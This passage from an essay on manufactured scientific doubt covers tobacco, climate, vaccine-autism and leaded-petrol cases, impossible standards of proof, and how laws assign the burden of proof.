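The propagandist in that model never influences the scientists. In *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, Holman and Bruner instead put a biased researcher inside the scientific community. This researcher uses methods that favour the wrong answer and isn't swayed by any evidence. The honest scientists, who take the results at face value, never settle on the truth. One remedy Holman and Bruner explored was to let scientists choose whom to trust. If honest scientists can ignore results that look too improbable, large studies help again, because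 a large study is unlikely to disagree with everyone else's by chance.

A company can bias a field even if all its scientists are honest. In *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017), Holman and Bruner considered honest scientists who use different methods. A company funds those whose methods tend to produce results that suit it, and they then publish more and train more students. Their example was a class of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Companies funded studies that measured heartbeats, which made the drugs look successful. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs were increasing them.

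They also found that independent funding can make the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. This is probably because a funder who rewards past success will favour the laboratories that company money has already made successful.

### What the models leave out

The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model interpret each result correctly but never ask why someone sent it to them. If they knew how many studies there were in total, and that the propagandist forwarded every unfavourable one, they could work out the truth from how few arrived. In the worked example, about three of the 20 studies go against the new treatment, whereas about 13 would if it were the worse one.

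These models also leave out arguments about a study's design and reviews that collect the studies, so they can't show how well piecemeal criticism works. In real life, journals prefer positive findings and researchers often leave negative ones unpublished. Publicising unfavourable results can therefore be a public service when it corrects a skewed sample, although it misleads a judge who would otherwise see a fair one.

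Weatherall and colleagues accept that a model cannot establish that the cigarette companies succeeded in this way. They argue that it strengthens the historical case, which seems reasonable, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect on real people.

### Messages about other causes

One way to obscure a well-established cause is to talk about other causes. The cigarette companies supported Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher who convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. His work was useful to them because it gave them something else to blame.

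In *'Nothing can be done until everything is done'*, Petticrew, Katikireddi and colleagues (2017) found that alcohol, food, soft drink and gambling companies all stressed how complex the harms are. Alcohol producers did so in 20 of 37 submissions on the World Health Organization's alcohol strategy. The harms usually are complex, but finding another cause doesn't make a product less harmful, just as learning that asbestos causes lung cancer doesn't make cigarettes any safer.

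*Manufacturing doubt* (Maani, van Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2022) tested how such "alternative causation" messages affect readers. Five randomised trials with members of an online survey panel covered tobacco, alcohol, sugary drinks and fossil fuels. In total, 3,284 people read a message from an industry-sponsored source and 3,297 read one from an independent source. Participants did not know who had written their message. On lung cancer, for example, one text from British American Tobacco listed diet, viruses, heredity and stress alongside smoking and ended with the "many gaps in knowledge". The independent text attributed more than 70 per cent of cases to smoking. Participants then said whether they were certain that the product increased the risk, uncertain, or certain that it did not.

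Maani and colleagues reported that people who had read an industry message had 60 per cent higher odds of being uncertain about the risk, or wrongly certain that there was none (odds ratio 1.60, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.28 to 1.99). The odds ratio was 2.24 among people who said they knew little or nothing about the subject, 1.85 among the moderately knowledgeable and 1.28 among the very knowledgeable.

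A 60 per cent increase in the odds is smaller than it sounds. It would, for example, raise the share of people giving a wrong or uncertain answer from 15 to 22 per cent, or from 50 to 62 per cent. Velvet Glove, Iron Fist (2022), a blog hostile to the study, put the shift at about seven per cent of participants. A similar shift across a whole country would still affect many people, but the participants answered straight after reading one short paragraph, and the effect may fade.

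The blog also objected that the researchers had hand-picked the industry texts and that most of the statements in them were true. The truth of the statements is a weak defence, since selective uncertainty works with true statements. The choice of texts is a more serious problem. One industry message, from DrinkWise, explained that nobody knows the lowest safe amount of alcohol in pregnancy, so the safest choice is not to drink at all. An honest adviser would handle the uncertainty that the 2017 posters misused in the same way. By contrast, a text from the Canadian body EducAlcool stated that no causal relationship had been shown between moderate drinking and breast cancer, which is a direct denial of the evidence for one. Pooling such different messages makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from mentioning other causes.

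The independent messages were not neutral either. One was "Alcohol is a Group 1 Carcinogen. Like Tobacco." This international classification grades how sure scientists are that something causes cancer, not how much cancer it causes, so a reader could easily conclude that a glass of wine is as dangerous as a packet of cigarettes. Everyone in the trials read one kind of message or the other, so the difference between the groups includes any certainty the independent messages added as well as any the industry messages removed.

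### Why uncertainty can raise the expected harm

In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz wrote a confidential memo advising US Republicans how to talk about the environment. According to CorpWatch's *USA*, he warned that the scientific debate on global warming was "closing [against us] but not yet closed" and saw "a window of opportunity to challenge the science". He predicted that voters would change their views if they came to think that scientists had settled the matter, so he told politicians to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". In a passage that Project Syndicate quotes, he instead asserted that the debate "remains open".

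Luntz's advice did not depend on any flaw in the science. The New Republic's *Frank Luntz On How To Pass A Climate Bill* reported that he later advised campaigners on how to win support for climate legislation. This suggests that he was selling wording rather than defending a belief.

The oil company ExxonMobil also expressed more doubt to the public than elsewhere. Brook et al. (2024), in *CDoH Essentials*, summarise a study by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes which found that 83 per cent of the company's peer-reviewed papers and 80 per cent of its internal documents accepted that climate change is real and human-caused. Only 12 per cent of its advertorials (paid articles in newspapers) did so, while 81 per cent expressed doubt.

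Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) argue in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* that uncertainty favours acting over waiting, the opposite of what Luntz assumed. They assume, as economists do in their models, that each extra degree of warming does more damage than the one before.

Suppose damage grows as the square of warming. If scientists are certain of 3 degrees, the damage is 9 units. If 2 and 4 degrees are equally likely, the average warming is still 3, but the damage is either 4 or 16 units, for an average of 10. Damage at 4 degrees is seven units higher than at 3, while damage at 2 degrees is only five units lower. With this formula, expected damage equals the square of the average warming plus the variance, a standard measure of how spread out the possibilities are. More generally, by Jensen's inequality, spreading out the possibilities around the same average increases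 expected damage whenever the damage curve bends upwards.

Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated how uncertainty about the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide affects the expected damage. They kept the average warming at about 3 degrees, where evidence from ancient climates and modern records converges, and increased the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5 degrees. Average damage rose from 9.3 to 14.8 units, and the chance of more than 5 degrees of warming rose from 0.06 to 14.5 per cent. The chance of less than 2 degrees also rose, to 42.5 per cent. Someone who wants to delay action can quote that last figure accurately and leave out the others.

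The argument works only if the uncertainty leaves average warming unchanged. Replacing a certain 3 degrees with an even chance of 1 or 4 lowers the average to 2.5 degrees and the expected damage to 8.5 units. Many people who talk about uncertainty probably mean that warming may turn out milder than scientists think, and a defender has to answer them with evidence about the average. If damage rose in a straight line with warming, uncertainty around the same average would not change the expected damage. The calculation also covers only the harm from continued emissions, and a decision has to weigh that against the cost of cutting them.

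Lewandowsky and colleagues add that research which reduces the uncertainty will reduce the expected damage, but this holds only if the findings leave the average unchanged. In the example above, research might reveal whether the true figure is 2 or 4 degrees. Before anyone knows the answer, the expected damage is still 10 units, and research lowers it only if people act on what they learn.

So uncertainty alone does not justify delay, even when it is real. Luntz's memo also suggested stressing the importance of "acting only with all the facts in hand". This avoids the problem because a judge who adopts that rule will wait no matter how large the expected damage is.

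## Demands for impossible proof

An attacker who persuades a judge to wait for all the facts, as Luntz advised, doesn't need to find any fault in the evidence, because nobody ever has all the facts.

Some demands for proof cannot be met by any evidence. For example, no number of studies could prove that a vaccine has never caused autism in any child. In a 2005 trial over the teaching of evolution, a federal judge called a demand of this kind a "scientifically unreasonable burden of proof". Some AI critics have also rejected correct solutions as insufficiently proved.

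Researchers could meet other standards only by harming people. The most direct test of whether smoking causes lung cancer would assign thousands of teenagers at random to smoke or not to smoke for 40 years. Random assignment is better evidence, because people who choose to smoke may also differ from non-smokers in their jobs or drinking, so the demand can sound like a request for better science. Researchers can sometimes run an ethical trial instead, and a critic who would accept one is making a demand they can meet. The Lung Health Study in North America randomly offered some of its 5,887 smokers a programme to help them quit, and over 14 years those smokers died at a lower rate than the rest.

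A standard can also rise whenever somebody meets it.

### Tobacco's rising standard

The cigarette companies complained that the early studies of lung cancer patients were merely statistical. When Wynder produced tumours in mice in 1953 by painting tar on their backs, the companies objected that this was very different from inhaling smoke. The objection was fair, and researchers spent years trying to answer it. In 1970 Oscar Auerbach and Cuyler Hammond reported lung cancer in beagles that had smoked through tubes in their windpipes. The Tobacco Institute publicly disputed the findings, but a research manager at the British cigarette maker Gallaher privately told his managing director that the experiment proved beyond reasonable doubt that smoke causes lung cancer in dogs, and that it very probably does so in people.

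The human evidence had also grown. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report drew on seven studies that had followed more than a million men. The industry kept saying that nobody had shown how smoke causes cancer. In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues found that a chemical in smoke damages a tumour-suppressing gene at the points where lung tumours often have mutations. Tobacco-funded scientists disputed that finding too. Philip Morris acknowledged the medical consensus on its website in 1999.

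Most of these objections had some merit individually, but no obtainable evidence could have met them all. Critics faulted the human studies for not being experiments, and the experiments for not being on humans. Only an experiment on humans would have satisfied both complaints, and nobody could ethically run one. Together, though, each kind of study made up for the other's main weakness.

### Why nobody can prove a zero effect

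No study can show that a vaccine has exactly zero effect on autism, because every estimate has an interval around it with some width. Researchers usually report a 95 per cent confidence interval, which they calculate by a method that captures the true value 95 per cent of the time if chance is the only source of error.

*Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (Hviid, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The study compared the rate of diagnosis among children who had received the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine with the rate among children of the same age who had not. It adjusted for sex, birth year, other vaccines, autism in siblings and other risk factors. The hazard ratio is the first rate divided by the second, so a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. It was 0.93,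 with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.02.

The upper end of that interval is a 2 per cent increase in the rate. About 1 per cent of the children had a diagnosis by the end of the study, so a 2 per cent increase would mean roughly one extra diagnosis for every 5,000 children. Someone can still truthfully say that the study has not ruled out a 1 per cent increase.

A bigger study would narrow the interval, but halving its width takes about four times as many participants, because random error shrinks with the square root of their number. The table shows roughly what intervals to expect from studies like the Danish one if the vaccine has no effect.

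| Children | Years of Danish births needed | Expected interval |
|---|---|---|
| 657,000 (the actual study) | 12 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| 2.6 million | 48 | 0.96 to 1.05 |
| 10.5 million | 192 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 66 million | 1,200 | 0.99 to 1.01 |

After 1,200 years, a critic could still say that nobody had ruled out an increase of half a per cent.

The table's figures hold only if the number of autism cases grows along with the number of children, since precision depends mainly on the number of cases. An earlier Danish study by the same group had 537,303 children but 738 cases. Its confidence intervals were 0.68 to 1.24 for autistic disorder and 0.65 to 1.07 for other autism diagnoses. The 2019 study had 22 per cent more children but nearly nine times as many cases, and its interval was far narrower.

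An attacker can make the interval wide again by asking about a smaller group. Critics had complained that earlier studies might have missed an effect confined to susceptible children, so Hviid and colleagues looked at children who had an autistic sibling, of whom there were only 838 at the start of the study. In an analysis that also counted siblings diagnosed later, the ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.87. This result doesn't support the critics, but it doesn't exclude quite a large effect in that group either. If it had excluded one, a critic could then have asked about children who had an autistic sibling and were also born prematurely.

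Adding participants also doesn't reduce errors that aren't due to chance. For instance, parents who notice early signs of autism might put off vaccinating, which would make the vaccine look protective. Comparing results from countries with different habits and records is a better check for such errors than studying another million Danish children.

Researchers can still show that an effect is too small to matter by stating in advance the smallest effect that would matter, then checking whether the confidence interval excludes it. If that threshold is a 10 per cent increase, the 2019 study's interval excludes it, but the earlier study's interval for autistic disorder does not. US regulators treat generic drugs in a similar way. They generally ask for a 90 per cent confidence interval for the copy's absorption that lies between 80 and 125 per cent of the original's, rather than proof that the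 body absorbs both identically.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told the public that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, in wording quoted by CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. On 19 November 2025, under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime opponent of vaccines, the CDC replaced its page on the subject. The new page, *Autism and Vaccines*, calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism".

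The CDC bases the change on the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality of the information they publish. It cites four official reviews, from 1991 to 2021, none of which found enough evidence to say whether vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough are linked to autism. It adds that seven vaccines are recommended in the first year of life, and that no study supports the claim that any of them does not cause autism. On MMR, the CDC accepts that reviewers found strong evidence of no association, but objects that this evidence comes only from observational studies. It says these studies cannot prove causation and overlook vulnerable subgroups, and that Danish results may not apply to American children, who follow a different vaccination schedule.

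In FactCheck.org's *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), David Mandell, a psychiatry professor at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the CDC's reasoning to "you haven't proven that ghosts don't exist". He explained that researchers can only repeat their studies until most of the evidence shows no association. A randomised trial of MMR would mean deliberately leaving children unprotected against measles, and Mandell noted that nobody runs randomised trials of parachutes either. Hviid saw no reason the Danish results would not apply in the United States, and he said that demanding proof about each infant vaccine reverses the burden of proof.

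Suspicion that vaccines cause autism has also shifted from one target to the next. It began with the MMR vaccine, after a fraudulent study by the British researcher Andrew Wakefield. When large studies found no link, suspicion moved to thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury, and then to aluminium and the number of vaccines given. Studies of each idea found no link. In July 2025, Hviid and other researchers reported no association between aluminium in vaccines and autism among 1.2 million Danish children.

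The CDC has a valid point about the individual vaccines. It reports the official reviews accurately, and FactCheck.org concedes that researchers have not tested every vaccine separately. A flat statement that vaccines do not cause autism goes further than the direct evidence on some of them. But the indirect evidence is strong, because researchers have tested the suspected ingredients and the total exposure. Separate results for each vaccine may also be unobtainable in some places. During the 2019 study, Danish children received diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough, polio and Hib vaccines in a single injection, so researchers could not use Danish data from those years to separate their effects.

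The page has barely changed since. Its heading still reads "Vaccines do not cause Autism", followed by an asterisk. The original footnote explained that the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the doctor who chairs the Senate health committee. Cassidy had secured that promise before voting to confirm Kennedy. Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the CDC replaced the footnote with a statement that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism", and changed nothing else. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of autism scientists, called the new footnote false because researchers know that the causes are primarily genetic. Even if the footnote were true, it would be a poor argument against the heading, because scientists can rule out one cause without knowing the real ones,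 just as police can rule out a suspect who was abroad on the night of a burglary without knowing who the burglar was.

The page was still in this form in September 2026. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research project had by then missed its deadline without producing evidence of a link. President Trump nevertheless ordered a reduction in the recommended childhood vaccines on 10 August, publicly blaming the shots for the rise in autism. Kennedy may sincerely believe that vaccines cause autism, in which case this may not be manufactured doubt in the strict sense, but the demand for proof is still impossible to meet.

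### Telling a fair demand from an unfair one

A demand for more evidence is often reasonable, and a defender with weak evidence has a motive to call the demand impossible. Three questions help a judge tell reasonable demands from impossible ones.

One test of a demand for more proof is whether the critic stated the standard in advance. Makers of generic drugs know the bioequivalence limits of 80 and 125 per cent before they begin. The CDC promises to update its page with "gold-standard science" but doesn't say what result would lead it to restore the old wording. This test can be unfair to honest critics, because some flaws only become visible once a study is finished. A critic who raises a new objection should at least explain why it matters and admit what the study did settle. If the critic is no more confident after a series of demands has been met, those demands probably weren't the real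 reason for the doubt.

It also matters whether any feasible result could meet the standard, and a judge can ask the critic to describe one that would. Researchers can work with an answer such as "an interval that excludes a 10 per cent increase", but not with "ruling out the possibility", because the interval never shrinks to a point.

Critics who demand impossible proof may not apply the same standard to their own position. The CDC rejects studies of hundreds of thousands of individual children because they are observational, yet it cites a correlation between aluminium in vaccines and rising autism rates as a reason for further study. That correlation comes from comparing two trends over time, which Mandell called the weakest kind of epidemiological evidence. The agency also picks out a 67 per cent higher risk of Asperger's syndrome for each extra milligram of aluminium, from a supplementary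 figure in the 2025 Danish study. The journal's editor pointed out that the study's secondary analyses made more than 540 comparisons. With the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 27 of those would look significant by chance even if aluminium had no effect.

Anyone could use the same tactic to argue the opposite. Hviid and colleagues found in 2019 that vaccinated girls had a statistically significant 21 per cent lower rate of autism than unvaccinated girls. It would be silly to conclude that the MMR vaccine protects girls from autism.

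The page also describes a study that found a threefold risk of autism after early hepatitis B vaccination, and says a 2014 review had judged it reliable. The journal's publisher retracted the study in May 2026 because of "fundamental methodological flaws", according to NOTUS's *The CDC's Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism*. The description was still on the page in September.

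### Setting the standard by the cost of each error

These questions can expose an impossible standard, but a judge still has to decide how high a possible one should be. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

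Suppose a claim has probability *p* of being true. Acting on it causes a loss *F* if it is false, and ignoring it causes a loss *M* if it is true. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F* from acting and *p* × *M* from ignoring the claim, so acting has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If acting on a false claim and ignoring a true one are equally bad, the judge should act once the claim is more likely than not. If ignoring a true claim is nine times as bad, a probability of just over 10 per cent is enough. A judge who insists on 95 per cent is treating acting on a false claim as 19 times worse than ignoring a true one, which may be right for some decisions but needs a reason. A judge who insists on certainty is treating ignoring a true claim as harmless.

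Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Heather Douglas replied to this kind of argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. For example, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin three times between 1978 and 1990, and counted a different number of cancers each time. Calling the borderline slides cancerous could lead to needless regulation, while calling them harmless could lead to people being poisoned. In later work, Douglas argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist requires but must not replace the evidence. Even if scientists could only report probabilities, a regulator would still have to decide one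 way or the other.

The right standard of proof depends on the decision as well as the claim. If the science had turned out to be wrong, a health warning on cigarette packets in 1954 would have cost the companies some sales, and a ban would have cost far more. Evidence too weak to justify a ban could therefore have been more than enough to justify a warning.

An opponent of vaccines can also use this argument, saying that autism is serious and that anything doctors inject into healthy babies should meet a high standard of safety. That is reasonable, and it is why researchers ran such large studies. But wrongly rejecting a safe vaccine also does harm. Measles kills roughly one to three of every thousand American children who catch it, and more children catch it when fewer are vaccinated. Cassidy made this point when he complained that the CDC's page would frighten some parents out of vaccinating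 their children. The page does not mention this harm.

Attackers can also exaggerate the cost of acting, as companies facing regulation often do, but a judge can ask for evidence of that cost and who would pay it. If a warning about cigarettes had been wrong, tobacco companies would have borne most of the loss, but it was smokers who died during the wait for proof. A company that sets the standard of proof by its own losses will demand far more evidence than its customers would.

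## Shifting the burden of proof and changing the question

A high standard of proof hurts only the side that has to meet it, so an attacker who argues for one also needs the burden of proof to fall on the defender.

### One body of evidence, opposite verdicts

Suppose the evidence suggests that a food additive is 60 per cent likely to be harmful and 40 per cent likely to be safe. The table shows the verdict under four rules. It takes "beyond reasonable doubt" to mean 95 per cent, although courts put no number on it.

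| Rule | The additive stays on sale if the probability of harm is | Verdict at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Maker must prove safety beyond reasonable doubt | 5% or less | Banned |
| Maker must prove safety on balance | below 50% | Banned |
| Regulator must prove harm on balance | 50% or less | Banned |
| Regulator must prove harm beyond reasonable doubt | below 95% | Stays on sale |

The two middle rules differ only when the evidence is exactly balanced, so moving the burden changes very little when the standard is low. At the 95 per cent standard, whoever bears the burden loses whenever the probability that the claim is true is between 5 and 95 per cent, which probably covers most real disputes.

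The burden of proof also affects how much evidence is produced. If the regulator has to prove harm, the maker has little reason to test the additive, because a bad result could end its sales and a good one would gain it nothing. The probability may then stay at 60 per cent for decades. A maker that has to prove safety will pay for tests, though it will be tempted to design them to produce favourable results.

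### From "is it safe?" to "has harm been proved?"

Tetraethyl lead, which stops engines knocking, went on sale in American petrol in 1923. Workers died in the plants that made it, and the makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later the US Surgeon General held a conference on whether it was safe. Nriagu (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that the companies treated the deaths as a factory problem that they could fix themselves. That left open the question of what exhaust fumes would do to everyone else.

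Robert Kehoe, a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents on leaded petrol, promised that the company would stop selling it at once "if it can be shown" that it endangered the public. But he said nobody should discard such a useful product "on the basis of opinion". Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl and its owners, said only "proofs of the fact" could justify stopping sales.

The critics had little proof. Leaded petrol had been on sale for two years, and most of the data came from the companies or studies they sponsored. According to *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018), nobody before the 1940s could measure lead in small enough quantities to understand its effects on health and the environment. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, told the conference that 999 out of 1,000 ordinary doctors would probably fail to recognise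 mild poisoning from inhaled lead.

A New York hospital director named de M. Touart suggested reversing the burden of proof by keeping leaded petrol off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. His rule was impossible to meet because it required conclusive proof. A weaker rule would have required Ethyl to show that street exposure was well below any harmful level, but with the instruments of the time, even that might have kept the product off sale for decades.

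A committee of experts reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease, and asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for the research and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry, which benefited from the lack of evidence.

Leaded petrol was nearly universal by 1950, and Nriagu puts American lead pollution from cars at over 270,000 tons a year by the early 1970s. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits in 1972, after concluding that the Clean Air Act did not require "irrefutable evidence of harm". A rapid phase-down took effect in 1986, and Mielke reports a remarkable fall in children's blood lead levels.

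When Kehoe made his argument in 1925, there was still little evidence that lead harmed the public, so his argument was not yet manufactured doubt. A 1975 defence of lead, quoted by Nriagu, is much harder to excuse. It claimed that the search for a factual case against lead had "produced nothing of substance".

### Questions that assert nothing

The Information Council for the Environment (1991), a campaign backed by American coal and electricity companies, asked, "If the earth is getting warmer, why is Minneapolis getting colder?" The campaign treated the cooling of Minneapolis as a given and invited readers to count it against global warming, without directly denying that the Earth was warming. A defender has to look up the city's temperature record and then explain that some places can cool while the global average rises.

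A question can create doubt even if nobody tries to answer it. The linguist Tom Roberts, in *Just-asking questions*, argues that a yes-or-no question puts both answers up for discussion without committing the asker to either. Readers expect a news outlet to tell them what is known, so when a headline asks whether something is true, they infer that nobody knows. This is a theory, and Roberts did not measure the effect on readers. But it explains why a publisher with no evidence for a claim might prefer to ask whether it is true.

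Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025), in *Is this a bullshit question?*, describe "just asking questions" as a covert way to change what a conversation takes for granted. By their definition, the asker doesn't care whether the answer is true, has another purpose for asking, and hides this. If challenged, the asker can deny having claimed anything. They distinguish this from "sealioning", in which someone hijacks a conversation, typically by repeating questions.

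Robinson and colleagues suggest that a sincere asker is willing to be surprised. A judge can check whether the asker took the last answer into account in the next question, even though the judge can't see whether the asker cares about the answer.

The sponsors of the 1991 campaign could avoid commitment too. Climate Files' *1991 Information Council for the Environment Climate Denial Ad Campaign* quotes a letter assuring an Arizona electricity company that the campaign knew the company reserved the right to distance itself. Some of the advertisements did make plain assertions that critics could test, including that there was "no hard evidence" of climate change.

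### Freedom, cost and motives

An attacker who is losing an argument about facts can start a different one. In the 1980s, when health groups wanted wider bans on cigarette advertising, the industry called a ban a "slippery slope". *Obsolete tobacco control themes can be hazardous to public health* recounts the industry's warning that alcohol, cars, salt and butter would be next. This argument was about freedom and had no bearing on whether cigarettes kill people. Campaigners dealt with it with fairly little effort, by printing a handbook of the industry's arguments and replies that others could reuse.

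When Kehoe appealed to the usefulness of leaded petrol, he changed the subject to what would be lost by banning it. Those benefits were relevant to the decision, but he used them as a reason to ignore any evidence of harm short of proof. Nriagu objects that this weighed immediate, well-advertised benefits against remote harms that nobody had yet been able to study.

Syngenta attacked the motives of Tyrone Hayes, the Berkeley biologist who had reported that the company's weedkiller atrazine disrupted the sexual development of frogs. In notes that a lawsuit later made public, Syngenta's communications manager proposed discrediting him and investigating his funding. A scientist's funding can be a good reason to check the work more carefully, but it doesn't show whether atrazine harms frogs, which other laboratories could test without trusting Hayes.

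Many people who raise concerns about freedom and cost are sincere. Someone can accept that smoking causes cancer and still oppose an advertising ban. A judge can distinguish sincere concerns from evasion by asking the speaker to accept or reject the factual claim before moving on.

### What theories of argument would block

Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop of Dublin, gave the classic account of presumption. A presumption in favour of a claim means that the claim stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever disputes it. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, stress that for Whately this meant only that the claim was already in place, not that it was probably true. Whately recognised presumptions in favour of existing institutions and prevailing opinion, among other things.

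Whately also thought that one presumption could rebut another. Someone who wants to lift a restriction can answer the presumption against change by saying that every restriction is an evil that needs justification. In May 1925 each side of the dispute over leaded petrol could have claimed a presumption. The petrol was off the market, so bringing it back would be a change, but a ban would be a restriction. Whately left such conflicts to common sense, which Godden and Walton consider a serious gap.

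The logician Alfred Sidgwick argued in 1884 that no authority decides who bears the burden of proof in everyday argument. The only penalty for ignoring the burden is that the audience may remain unconvinced. A regulator or court can assign the burden and enforce it, but a newspaper reader can only decide whom to believe.

Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, separates the burden of proof for the whole dispute, which the parties should ideally settle at the outset, from smaller burdens that move back and forth as they argue. In his example, a woman claims compensation for a dress she says she left at a dry cleaner's, but she has lost the receipt and the cleaner has no record of the dress. She loses because she had to prove that she handed it over, and she can't do that by pointing out that the cleaner can't prove she didn't. Placing the overall burden on Ethyl in advance would have blocked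 Kehoe's move in the same way.

The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst proposed that whoever advances a standpoint must defend it if asked. On its own, this rule favours whoever asserts least, because a company that calls its product safe would have to defend that claim, while one that only asks for proof of harm, as Kehoe did, would not. Walton recognises a type of dispute in which one side tries to prove something and the other only casts doubt, and there the whole burden of proof falls on the first side.

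The philosopher Charles Hamblin suggested keeping a public record of each speaker's commitments, the statements that speaker has made or accepted. Questions can add to this record. Someone who answers yes or no to "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" becomes committed to having cheated. Walton would let the person asked demand evidence for what the question presupposes. Under that rule, the 1991 campaigners would have had to show that Minneapolis was cooling and explain why this mattered.

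Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, points out that a player in Hamblin's formal game could evade the commitment record by answering "No commitment" to every question. Walton's own games give each player a second, hidden set of commitments. If a player denies one of these, it moves to the public record, where the opponent can use it as a premise. The hidden set is fixed in a formal game, but in a real dispute a judge has to infer it from what people have said and done. The cigarette companies' internal documents made this inference possible, but decades late.

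A record also helps when someone changes the question, because it shows that the original claim is still unanswered. Another of Van Eemeren and Grootendorst's rules requires an attack to address the standpoint the other side actually advanced. The slippery slope argument would therefore fail as an answer to the claim that smoking kills, but would be allowed in a debate about advertising.

### What happened when laws moved the burden

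The simplest way to see where a law places the burden is to ask what happens when nobody has good evidence.

| Law | New product | Product already on sale |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law since 1962 | Stays off the market | Loses approval unless there is good evidence that it works |
| REACH, the EU's chemicals law, since 2007 | Stays off the market | Companies had to register it by 2018 at the latest or stop selling it |
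| US toxic substances law, 1976 to 2016 | Went on sale unless the EPA acted within 90 days | Stayed on sale |
| US toxic substances law since 2016 | Stays off the market until the EPA reaches a decision | Stays on sale, but the EPA must work through the list and can more easily order tests |

Before 1962, American drug makers had to submit evidence that a drug was safe but not that it worked, and they could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration did not object in time. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly abroad, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Makers now had to show that a drug worked, using well-controlled studies. Regulators applied the new requirement to drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 they had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. About 30 per cent of the products had therefore been sold without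 adequate evidence that they worked as claimed.

The new burden also had a drawback. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from more than 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it, and argued that patients had lost more than they gained. However, the fall had begun before 1962, and some of the missing drugs would presumably have been useless.

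The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 allowed some 62,000 existing chemicals to stay on the market without review. The EPA generally needed some evidence of risk before it could order a company to run tests, and without tests it often had none. In the law's first three decades, the agency required testing of only about 200 of these chemicals. It spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, but in 1991 a court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. In 2016 Congress removed the requirement to choose the "least burdensome" measure. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported into the United States.

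REACH's rule is "no data, no market". It covers chemicals that a company makes or imports in quantities of at least a tonne a year, and companies had registered about 21,500 substances by the 2018 deadline. Companies can register a chemical without testing it by using existing data or results from similar chemicals, and regulators have found important information missing from many files. Europe still got at least some safety information on thousands of chemicals that American regulators had never required anyone to test. The authorities usually still have to show an unacceptable risk before they can restrict a registered chemical, but for some of the most hazardous ones, companies have to apply for permission.

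### Where the burden should lie

REACH cites the precautionary principle, which has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out demands for certainty before acting but doesn't assign the burden of proof. The stronger version, which a group of scientists and activists adopted at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, puts that burden on whoever proposes an activity.

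The stronger version can support opposite conclusions when doing nothing is also dangerous. Opponents of a vaccine could use it to block the vaccine, and doctors could use it to argue against leaving children unvaccinated. In an easier case from Walton, a man who picks up a gun treats it as loaded because he doesn't know whether it is. That works because the precaution has almost no downside for him, unlike refusing a vaccine or a new drug.

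A more general objection is that someone must bear the burden of proof, and putting it on challengers protects false claims as well as true ones. Henderson and the other critics of leaded petrol were challengers in 1925. So were Barry Marshall and Robin Warren in the 1980s, when they argued that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, which many doctors still blamed on stress and acid. Making every challenger prove his case would have shielded the link between smoking and cancer from attack, but it would also have hindered these challengers.

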